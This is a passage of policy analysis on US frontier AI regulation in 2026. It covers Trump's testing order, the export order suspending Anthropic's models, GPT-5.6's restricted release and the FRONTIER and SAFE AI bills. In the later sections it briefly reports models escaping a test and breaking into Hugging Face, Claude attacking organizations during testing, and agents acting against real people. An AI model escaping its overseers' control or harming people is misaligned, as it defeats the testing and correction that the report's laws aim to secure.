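President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had made some disclosure compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Companies developing or planning a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their red teaming (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

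The order did not clearly require anyone to run a test. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, published guidance on red teaming, companies only had to report any tests they had already run on dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and self-replication. The order also gave officials no power to block a release based on the results.

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration called the reporting requirement overly burdensome, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). He could end the requirement on his own because Congress had never enacted it.

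Trump's administration kept the testing body that Biden's had set up within NIST and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It tests models by agreement with their developers, mainly for risks involving hacking, biology and chemical weapons. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs under Biden.

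### Why Mythos Preview changed minds

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that took over AISI's simulated company network. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it could find very complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them, which greatly shortens the time hackers need to prepare an attack. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities. The company did not offer it to the public, but gave early access through Project Glasswing to a small group of companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they could repair flaws before criminals found them.

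Until then, Trump's main aim had been to remove rules on AI, and in December 2025 he had ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the release of Mythos caused a "sea change in Washington on AI policy". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who now took the risk seriously and wanted an executive order, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

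Mythos Preview probably influenced officials because they already knew hacking was a danger. The government had agencies that fought hackers every day, and it could use the model to defend its own networks. The model was also obviously dangerous in the wrong hands, and it was the kind of technical advance that drew federal officials' attention in Schiff's study. It was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because its announcement harmed nobody.

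The policy that followed was correspondingly narrow. The tests in Trump's order cover only hacking, while Biden's order had also asked for test results on biological weapons and self-replication.

### The draft of May and the order of June

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on May 21. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him to relay the industry's fear that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. But days earlier, his longtime ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the pro-Trump right had urged him to make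 testing mandatory.

Twelve days later, Trump privately signed almost the same text:

| | Draft of May 21 | Order of June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's early access | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Duty to take part | None | None |
| Licensing | Expressly denied | Denied in the same words |
| Who decides which models count | Director of the National Security Agency | Same |
| Commerce Department's role | The director of NIST advises | The secretary of commerce advises, through the director of NIST |

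The draft order, like the signed one, made testing voluntary. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the whole draft, which describes a "voluntary framework" and contains no penalty for not taking part. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the length of the access period the only substantive difference between the two texts. Some reports therefore wrongly described the signed order as a retreat from compulsory testing. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, for example, called the 90-day review in the draft "mandatory".

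Sacks therefore gained little. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, wrote in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks may have won the battle over timing but "lost the war". The shorter period still matters to testers because some evaluations take weeks. Some in the industry had wanted only 14 days. Both versions set a maximum period but no minimum, so a developer could give the government just one day.

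### Classified tests and "covered frontier models"

The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three agencies 60 days to set up the system: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. Several White House officials and the Commerce Department advise them.

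The agencies had to develop a classified process, including a threshold, for measuring how well a model can hack. The NSA's director can designate a model that exceeds the threshold a "covered frontier model". Because the threshold is based on hacking ability and not training compute, a small model that hacks well would qualify, which avoids Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

The drawback is that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that the public cannot comment on the criteria, though it usually can on federal standards, and that foreign developers may hesitate to give models to an American spy agency. Some secrecy is justified because developers could train a model to do well on a published test. But officials could publish the kinds of ability that count while keeping the test questions secret.

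The order also had the agencies design a framework for early access. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days, and then choose "trusted partners" with officials. The partners get the model early and use it to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The 30-day period comes before release to the partners, so the public may have to wait longer. News reports often described it instead as a period before public release.

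The order does not specify what happens if the government finds a serious danger. Section 3(c) provides that "nothing in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This only prevents officials from using that section as the legal basis for such a requirement. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws.

### The export order against Anthropic

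Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It had the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected customers. On June 12, the company received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

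Export controls normally limit what companies may send abroad. The government can also require a license before a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". McGuire, who had not seen the letter, described it as the kind of private notice Commerce uses to tell a company that a particular item now needs a license. He found it unclear how the rules applied to people who only use a model over the internet.

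The government apparently feared that people could get past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the bypass technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that every model has narrow weaknesses like this and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

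Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders could not check its account because the government had not published its evidence. The company also said that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release. If so, taking part in voluntary tests did not assure Anthropic that it could keep the model on sale for even a week.

In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable became available to the public again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier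 models before release. The company had earlier resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

Before that dispute ended, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, its next model. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

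On June 26 OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected a staggered release, but not government approval of each customer. CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on July 9.

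OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary but did not want it to become the "long-term default". A White House official denied that the government had cleared the model. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

### A framework nobody could photograph

Officials finished the framework by the start of August and presented it to selected companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, on August 4. They did not plan to publish it, and they did not let the companies scan or photograph it.

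Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes the framework, based on accounts from several people who had heard about the meetings. During a review, the government would store the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and keep detailed logs. These rules partly address the security concerns that S. 2938 raised. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so the framework does little about dangers during development or internal use. The models that broke out of tests that summer did so before release.

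The framework reportedly covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and it does not clearly define either condition. One person told Axios that the definition amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean". Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that open-weight models are exempt, but that officials told companies they were considering including them.

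The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did, but cannot recall published weights. AISI had also found that the best open-weight models were only months behind closed ones in hacking. McGuire did not see how the administration could allow an open model as capable as Mythos if it took the concerns about Fable seriously.

The best argument for the exemption is that many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and a framework based on cooperation would not reach their developers. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese models in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But American companies also publish open-weight models, and the government could invite them to take part.

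Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports fears that the framework's secrecy would keep companies outside the briefings from volunteering for review. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that usually opposes regulation, criticized the framework as "hidden" and "black-boxed".

The White House had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that companies were relying on memory for its details, and that it contained no procedure for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models. It was unclear in August whether any foreign government would get early access. Britain's AISI lost its early access in September and got it back in October.

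### Is the testing voluntary?

Companies can legally refuse to take part, because the order creates no duty to do so and no penalty for refusing. There is no known case of the government punishing a developer for declining a test. The export order does not show such retaliation, because Anthropic had cooperated with the tests.

But Anthropic had resisted a similar request, and it lost its best models about two weeks before OpenAI got its request. OpenAI would have risked the same treatment by refusing, though it may also have shared the White House's concerns about hacking. A leading American developer would be taking a large commercial risk by saying no, even if the White House sincerely regards such requests as voluntary. McGuire thought the order's voluntary regime was "obviously kind of mandatory". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was using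 existing powers to create "a backdoor licensing regime".

For closed frontier models, this is close to a release gate, and in one respect it is stronger than S. 2938, which would require only participation. It lacks features of a good gate, such as a published standard, a deadline for the government's decision, and a way to appeal. An official who dislikes a company could delay its model on weak evidence. Anthropic had particular reason to worry because the Pentagon had labeled it a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

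Export controls are also a clumsy safety tool. They can keep a company's foreign employees from using a dangerous unreleased model, but not its American employees. They depend on a risk from foreign access, even if the main danger is an American criminal or the model itself. And officials are likely to use them, like other emergency orders, only after noticing a problem.

The framework could become harder to avoid even without threats. Ropes & Gray points out that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become the expected standard of care. A developer that skipped the government's tests might then look careless to customers or a court after a disaster.

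### Preparation for a law or a substitute for one?

Supporters of executive testing can argue that it builds the capacity a law would need, much as enforcing the old drug law prepared the FDA for the 1938 one. If Congress required tests of AI models, it could now assign the work to people who have already run such tests and who have secure computers and working relationships with developers. The history of CAISI supports this argument. Trump's repeal ended Biden's reporting duty, but a testing body remained and was ready to examine GPT-5.6 at short notice.

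However, much of the new capacity is of limited use to legislators. They cannot easily base a public standard on classified benchmarks, and the NSA is poorly suited to enforcing a law when companies may challenge its decisions in open court. Even CAISI has become less open since June, when officials told it to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Frazier and Rozenshtein also doubt that CAISI has the resources to review every model that might be waiting, and cite one recent three-month period in which companies released six.

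Executive testing could make a law seem unnecessary, as AISI may have done in Britain, but in the United States the events of June gave companies a reason to want one. In its statement on the directive, Anthropic called for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", under which the government could block unsafe releases. OpenAI wanted a "repeatable process" for future models. Frazier and Rozenshtein had already concluded in May, when Trump refused to sign the draft, that stability would have to come from Congress.

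A company that could suddenly lose its main product will see advantages in fixed rules. But it won't necessarily support strict rules, and might prefer a law that mainly limits what the government can do.

The claim that executive testing weakens the case for a law would be stronger if the framework started working smoothly. Developers would have terms they had helped write, and the president could tell Congress that the problem was under control. But any president can revoke the order behind the framework, as Trump revoked Biden's, so only a statute would oblige the next administration to keep testing.

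## The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act: outside evaluators and emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed his order. In July they introduced a reworked version of its frontier rules as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Trahan revised in November. Like the Illinois law, these proposals rely mainly on private evaluators. The July bill would also let the secretary of commerce shut a model down.

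### From the June draft to the July bill

The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also covered job training, cybersecurity, research and fraud. Its frontier rules would have established CAISI in law and directed it to license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire one. In the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the sponsors argued that private organizations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". In exchange for these rules, the draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

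The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. The sponsors then spent seven weeks revising it. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the July bill, they dropped the unrelated sections, narrowed the preemption of state law, and divided developers into three tiers instead of two. They also added emergency orders. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the new bill had five original cosponsors.

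The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a September committee vote and new language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). House leaders put off AI legislation until after the November elections.

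### Three tiers of developer

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places more duties on companies as they grow. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years and include those of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
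| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government, get a yearly audit, and summarize the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Also hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

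These tiers would cover some well-funded companies that fall below SB 53's revenue floor. But a company has to meet both the revenue and spending tests to reach a higher tier, so one with no revenue could spend $20 billion and stay in the lowest. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is strange because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing.

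The duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- helped someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that public sources could not
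- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than California's because it includes any "loss of control", whether or not anyone gets hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack within 72 hours, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could dispute whether an incident qualifies.

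### The framework, the audit and the IVO

A large developer's safety framework must explain how the company sets risk thresholds, tests its models against them, and uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. Under state laws, the company largely decides how demanding its framework is. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements, so a company could not satisfy the law with an empty plan. The under secretary would decide how strict those requirements are.

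The yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, with the same rules on financial ties and fees. It checks only whether the developer has followed its framework.

The IVO has the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. It can see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, and its work covers internal use as well as released products. At least every six months, it reports to the company and the government at the same time. If it finds that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

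The IVO judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer skipped a $10 million safeguard that could halve the risk, because the IVO compares only total benefits with total risk.

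Asking whether the company has taken every reasonable precaution would be a better test than counting the model's benefits, and easier to apply. Counting benefits has some merit, because delaying a useful product can also hurt people, as Peltzman's study of drug law illustrates. But the benefits would go largely to the company and its customers, while a pandemic would kill people who had never used the model. Safety specialists also have no particular skill in forecasting a model's economic value, and the developer, which has the best information on that, will want a high estimate.

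### Three invented developers

Suppose three companies have each used more than 10^26 operations to train a model that could help a novice make a pathogen. Wren has had $20 million in revenue over three years and spent $600 million on AI. Heron has had $300 million in revenue and spent $4 billion. Condor has had $40 billion in revenue and spent $90 billion.

Wren can release its model without testing it for this danger. It must publish a report that covers the model's intended uses and any risk assessments made under a safety framework, which it isn't required to have.

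Heron must have a framework. If Heron promises in it to hold back a model like this one but releases the model anyway, the company faces a fine of up to $1 million a day, and the attorney general can ask a court to enforce the promise. Heron may redact its public report but must send officials the full version. The report is not due until the day of release, so officials might not learn of the danger before then.

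Condor's IVO may discover the problem while employees are still using the model internally, and recommend stronger safeguards. Condor then has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether that is adequate. The July bill penalizes Condor for missing these deadlines but doesn't expressly require it to follow the recommendations. Condor could release the model during this exchange. If the IVO considers the danger imminent, it must alert the secretary, who must consider an emergency order but doesn't have to issue one.

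None of the three has to pass a test before release. Heron and Condor need a current registration, but that doesn't depend on test results. The bill relies on continuing assessment and a power to stop a model, so a model goes on sale if officials do nothing. Under a release gate, it couldn't go on sale until officials approved it, which is how drug approval has worked since 1962.

Continuing assessment suits AI in some respects, because it covers internal use and can catch a model that becomes more dangerous after release as people build tools around it. It works less well for open-weight models, because an emergency order can't recall weights that Condor has already published. Congress could require approval before a company publishes the weights of a model that the company's own tests show to be dangerous, even if it is unwilling to require approval for every model.

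OpenAI has asked for more than the July bill would require. In September it called for mandatory federal rules, including "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. If OpenAI means a gate that a model can fail, sponsors can no longer assume that the whole industry would resist one.

### How an emergency order would work

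The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier developer's model, including Wren's, if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, but a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the bill wouldn't require the secretary to expect a disaster soon, so these emergency orders would be easier to issue than their name suggests.

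The secretary needs only a preliminary judgment to issue a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

Suppose Condor receives a provisional order on March 1 and asks for a hearing on March 11, the last possible day. The secretary must decide by April 10 and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order expires on April 15 if the secretary does nothing more. If the secretary issues a final order on April 10, it runs until July 9. Except on constitutional grounds, Condor can't challenge either order in court until the secretary issues the final one. It must sue in the federal district court in Washington,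 D.C., which can overturn the final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The model stays off during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

The FRONTIER Act's process is much fairer than what happened to Anthropic in June 2026, when it lost two models to an export order based on evidence it said it had only heard described. Under the bill, every order must describe the danger and state what would end the restriction, and Congress must get a copy within three days. But the export order lasted 18 days. A provisional order of that length could end before a court could review it, and the bill requires the secretary to publish an order only if it is final. Letting a judge review provisional orders within a week or so would fix this without leaving a dangerous model running, since the order could stay in force during the review.

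The bill also makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use export controls, but only if they gave a different main reason, such as ordinary espionage. The fine for defying an order is up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

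A rival House bill, introduced the same day by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also require developers to be able to slow or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), published by Lieu's office. SB 1047 contained a shutdown duty, but the FRONTIER Act does not, which is odd because an order to suspend a model is of little use if the developer cannot carry it out.

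### The November revisions and the SAFE AI Act

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revised bill no longer displaces stronger state laws. It also changes the rules on evaluators' access, has the government assign evaluators to developers, and provides for corrective orders. These orders would fill the largest gap in the July bill, which gave officials few options between a recommendation that Condor could ignore and an emergency shutdown.

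The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The sponsors promised safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers (Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft they released on December 2 goes much further than the July FRONTIER Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a third bill, the MONITOR Act, at about the same time.

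| | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act, draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | IVOs that developers choose | IVOs that the government assigns | Government staff inside the companies | IVOs |
| Condition for release | None | No binding federal safety standards | Meet standards set by the government | Government approval |
| Stronger state laws | Overridden in three areas | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

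Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act would therefore make a model's release conditional on safety testing. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research.

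Most of the draft's measures would not apply for 18 months, though the emergency powers would start almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem. Eighteen months is a long time in AI, but a regulator that had to place testers in several companies and write the first binding standards could hardly be ready in six months. Congress could shorten the wait by starting with the dangers that testers already know how to measure, such as hacking.

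In the Senate, Maria Cantwell's October framework also combines federal standards with continuous testing. Like the SAFE AI Act, it rejects the idea that companies should set their own standards. Keeping companies from doing so was also the main demand of a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). The letter's signers, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

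### Is preemption worth the price?

Preemption of state laws was the most valuable thing the sponsors could offer industry and Republicans. Obernolte and Trahan argued for a single national framework in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), and Republican sponsors of the July bill stressed that it would avoid a patchwork of state rules. OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on frontier safety. A Senate draft reported in September made a similar trade, combining preemption with a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

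Safety groups thought the June draft would preempt far too much state law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling", ArcaMax reports, and ARI ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the draft a "disastrous proposal" in Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. The group objected that the draft would replace state action with federal oversight that did not exist yet.

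The July bill was narrower. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, and apply general laws to AI companies. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Lori Trahan's office, names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

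That changed some people's minds, including Charlie Bullock's. Bullock, who works at LawAI, had written in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) that the June draft was the best federal framework so far but would do more harm than good because it would preempt state laws. He called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in a comment included in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise from Lori Trahan's office. The collection leaves out the bill's opponents but includes some reservations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

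AVERI was right about the timing. The preemption clause has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and get their first audits. The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the government licensed the first one able to take a client, and the bill sets no deadline for that licensing. If the bill had become law in January 2027, California would have lost the power to enforce SB 53's rules on safety frameworks a year before any federal framework was due. The June draft would have ended preemption after three years, but the July version sets no end date.

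Apart from the timing, the July bill was a good trade for the laws that existed, because it matches or exceeds them on audits, reports of lost control and powers to stop a model. It may even let states pass stronger laws that make developers test their own models and hold back dangerous ones, as New York's legislature wanted in 2025, because such laws don't require disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. A court might disagree, because the clause that preserves state powers over the use of AI excludes duties concerning "evaluation, or release".

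State officials could no longer write new rules in the three areas but would help enforce the federal ones. A state attorney general could choose to receive reports and sue violators. If the US attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would pause, so an administration friendly to a company could take over the case and pursue it gently. The sponsors compared their June version of this arrangement to the Clean Air Act, an awkward model because it generally lets states set stricter limits on factories.

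Preemption faces resistance in Republican as well as Democratic states. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, is a vocal critic of AI and has proposed a citizens' bill of rights on it, according to Gizmodo. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards.

By December, none of the three main bills preempted stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. But Obernolte had not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, although the two were still talking. His absence is some evidence that preemption had been a condition of his support. Maloy's sponsorship of the SAFE AI Act shows that not every Republican requires preemption, but her support alone left the bill far short of a majority in the Republican-controlled House.

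The disagreement is mainly about whether Congress would keep a federal law up to date. If it would, states would lose little by giving up their own frontier rules. But Congress's record on technology gives little reason to expect regular updates, and Carson's description of state legislators as a "backstop" fits the history of AI law so far. If a bill cannot pass without preemption, advocates would do best to insist that preemption start only when the federal duties do and expire after a few years. Congress would then have to revise the law if it wanted to keep preempting state rules.

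### Who should choose the evaluator?

The other main dispute is about payment, because under the July bill a very large developer picks and pays its own IVO. Credit-rating agencies worked on similar terms before the 2008 financial crisis, and they gave high ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. IVOs could be even more tempted to please their clients because they would have so few. If five companies qualified as very large and one IVO served two of them, losing either might cost it half its income.

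The bill has several protections against this. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry before it gets a license. Officials receive its report at the same time as the company does, so it cannot quietly soften the report after the company complains. The under secretary can order another assessment to check the IVO's findings. If models the IVO verified turn out to be unsafe, the under secretary must revoke its license, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to act.

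However, the July text bars only the yearly auditor from charging fees that depend on results. For IVOs, it leaves conflicts of interest to later rules. It also makes a licensed IVO immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some immunity is probably necessary, since no small firm could insure itself against liability for a pandemic. But the bill protects careless evaluators almost as much as careful ones. Allowing suits for gross negligence but capping the damages would keep the work insurable and still give IVOs a financial reason to be thorough.

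Supporters of private evaluation answer that the alternatives are worse. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, argues that competing verifiers can adapt faster than fixed rules. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which had attacked compulsory testing in Blackburn's draft, praised the FRONTIER Act as "light-touch". Lori Trahan's office collected both comments. But competition helps only if evaluators compete to find problems. When developers choose the evaluator, an IVO can also win business by being quick and agreeable.

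Having the government assign evaluators, as in Trahan's revision, removes most of that incentive even if companies still pay, because a developer cannot replace an IVO that writes a critical report. Government testers, as in the SAFE AI Act, would depend on politicians rather than on developers' money, and the Trump administration has already told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its reviews. Assigned private evaluators, with a government laboratory able to repeat their tests, would be harder for either a company or a president to control.

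However evaluators are chosen, they won't help much without good methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's federal proposal, points out that the proposal's audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". The FRONTIER Act has applicants for an IVO license propose their own methods, so officials would have to judge methods that nobody has yet agreed on. Developers may need auditors well before there is such agreement. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors.

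## The Senate talks of September 2026 and the claim of a closing window

In early September 2026, Senate leaders seemed about to introduce a frontier AI bill. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating a draft that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, and OpenAI announced that the policy window was open. By September 29 the talks had stalled. Advocates of AI laws had been warning since at least 2024 that a window was closing, and the stall seems to prove them right, though they mean several different things by the warning. Most versions of it are reasons to hurry, but one is a reason to hold out for a better law.

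### The summer's break-ins

Three disclosures came before the talks. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported that Claude had attacked three organizations during testing. In August, Britain's AISI disclosed that agents in one of its evaluations had acted against real people.

These incidents meet most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. They were sudden and unusual, and some officials learned of them from a company's blog, at the same time as the public. Nobody had to prove that AI was responsible, because the testers reported it. But the hacks did little harm, and no deaths or injuries came to light. Solender observes that Congress now passes big bipartisan laws mostly in crises, and cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws of 2021 and 2022. The gun law came a month after a gunman killed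 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas.

In Congress, they strengthened the sponsors' argument but won few new votes. House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the "kill switch" bill within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had planned a markup (a session to amend and vote on a bill) before the August recess. Stan reports that Cruz canceled it to focus on child safety.

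### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Alarm grew in the second week of September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that one of his reasons was that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI gave similar warnings. On September 14 AI stocks fell worldwide after the leaders of some of the largest companies called for slower development.

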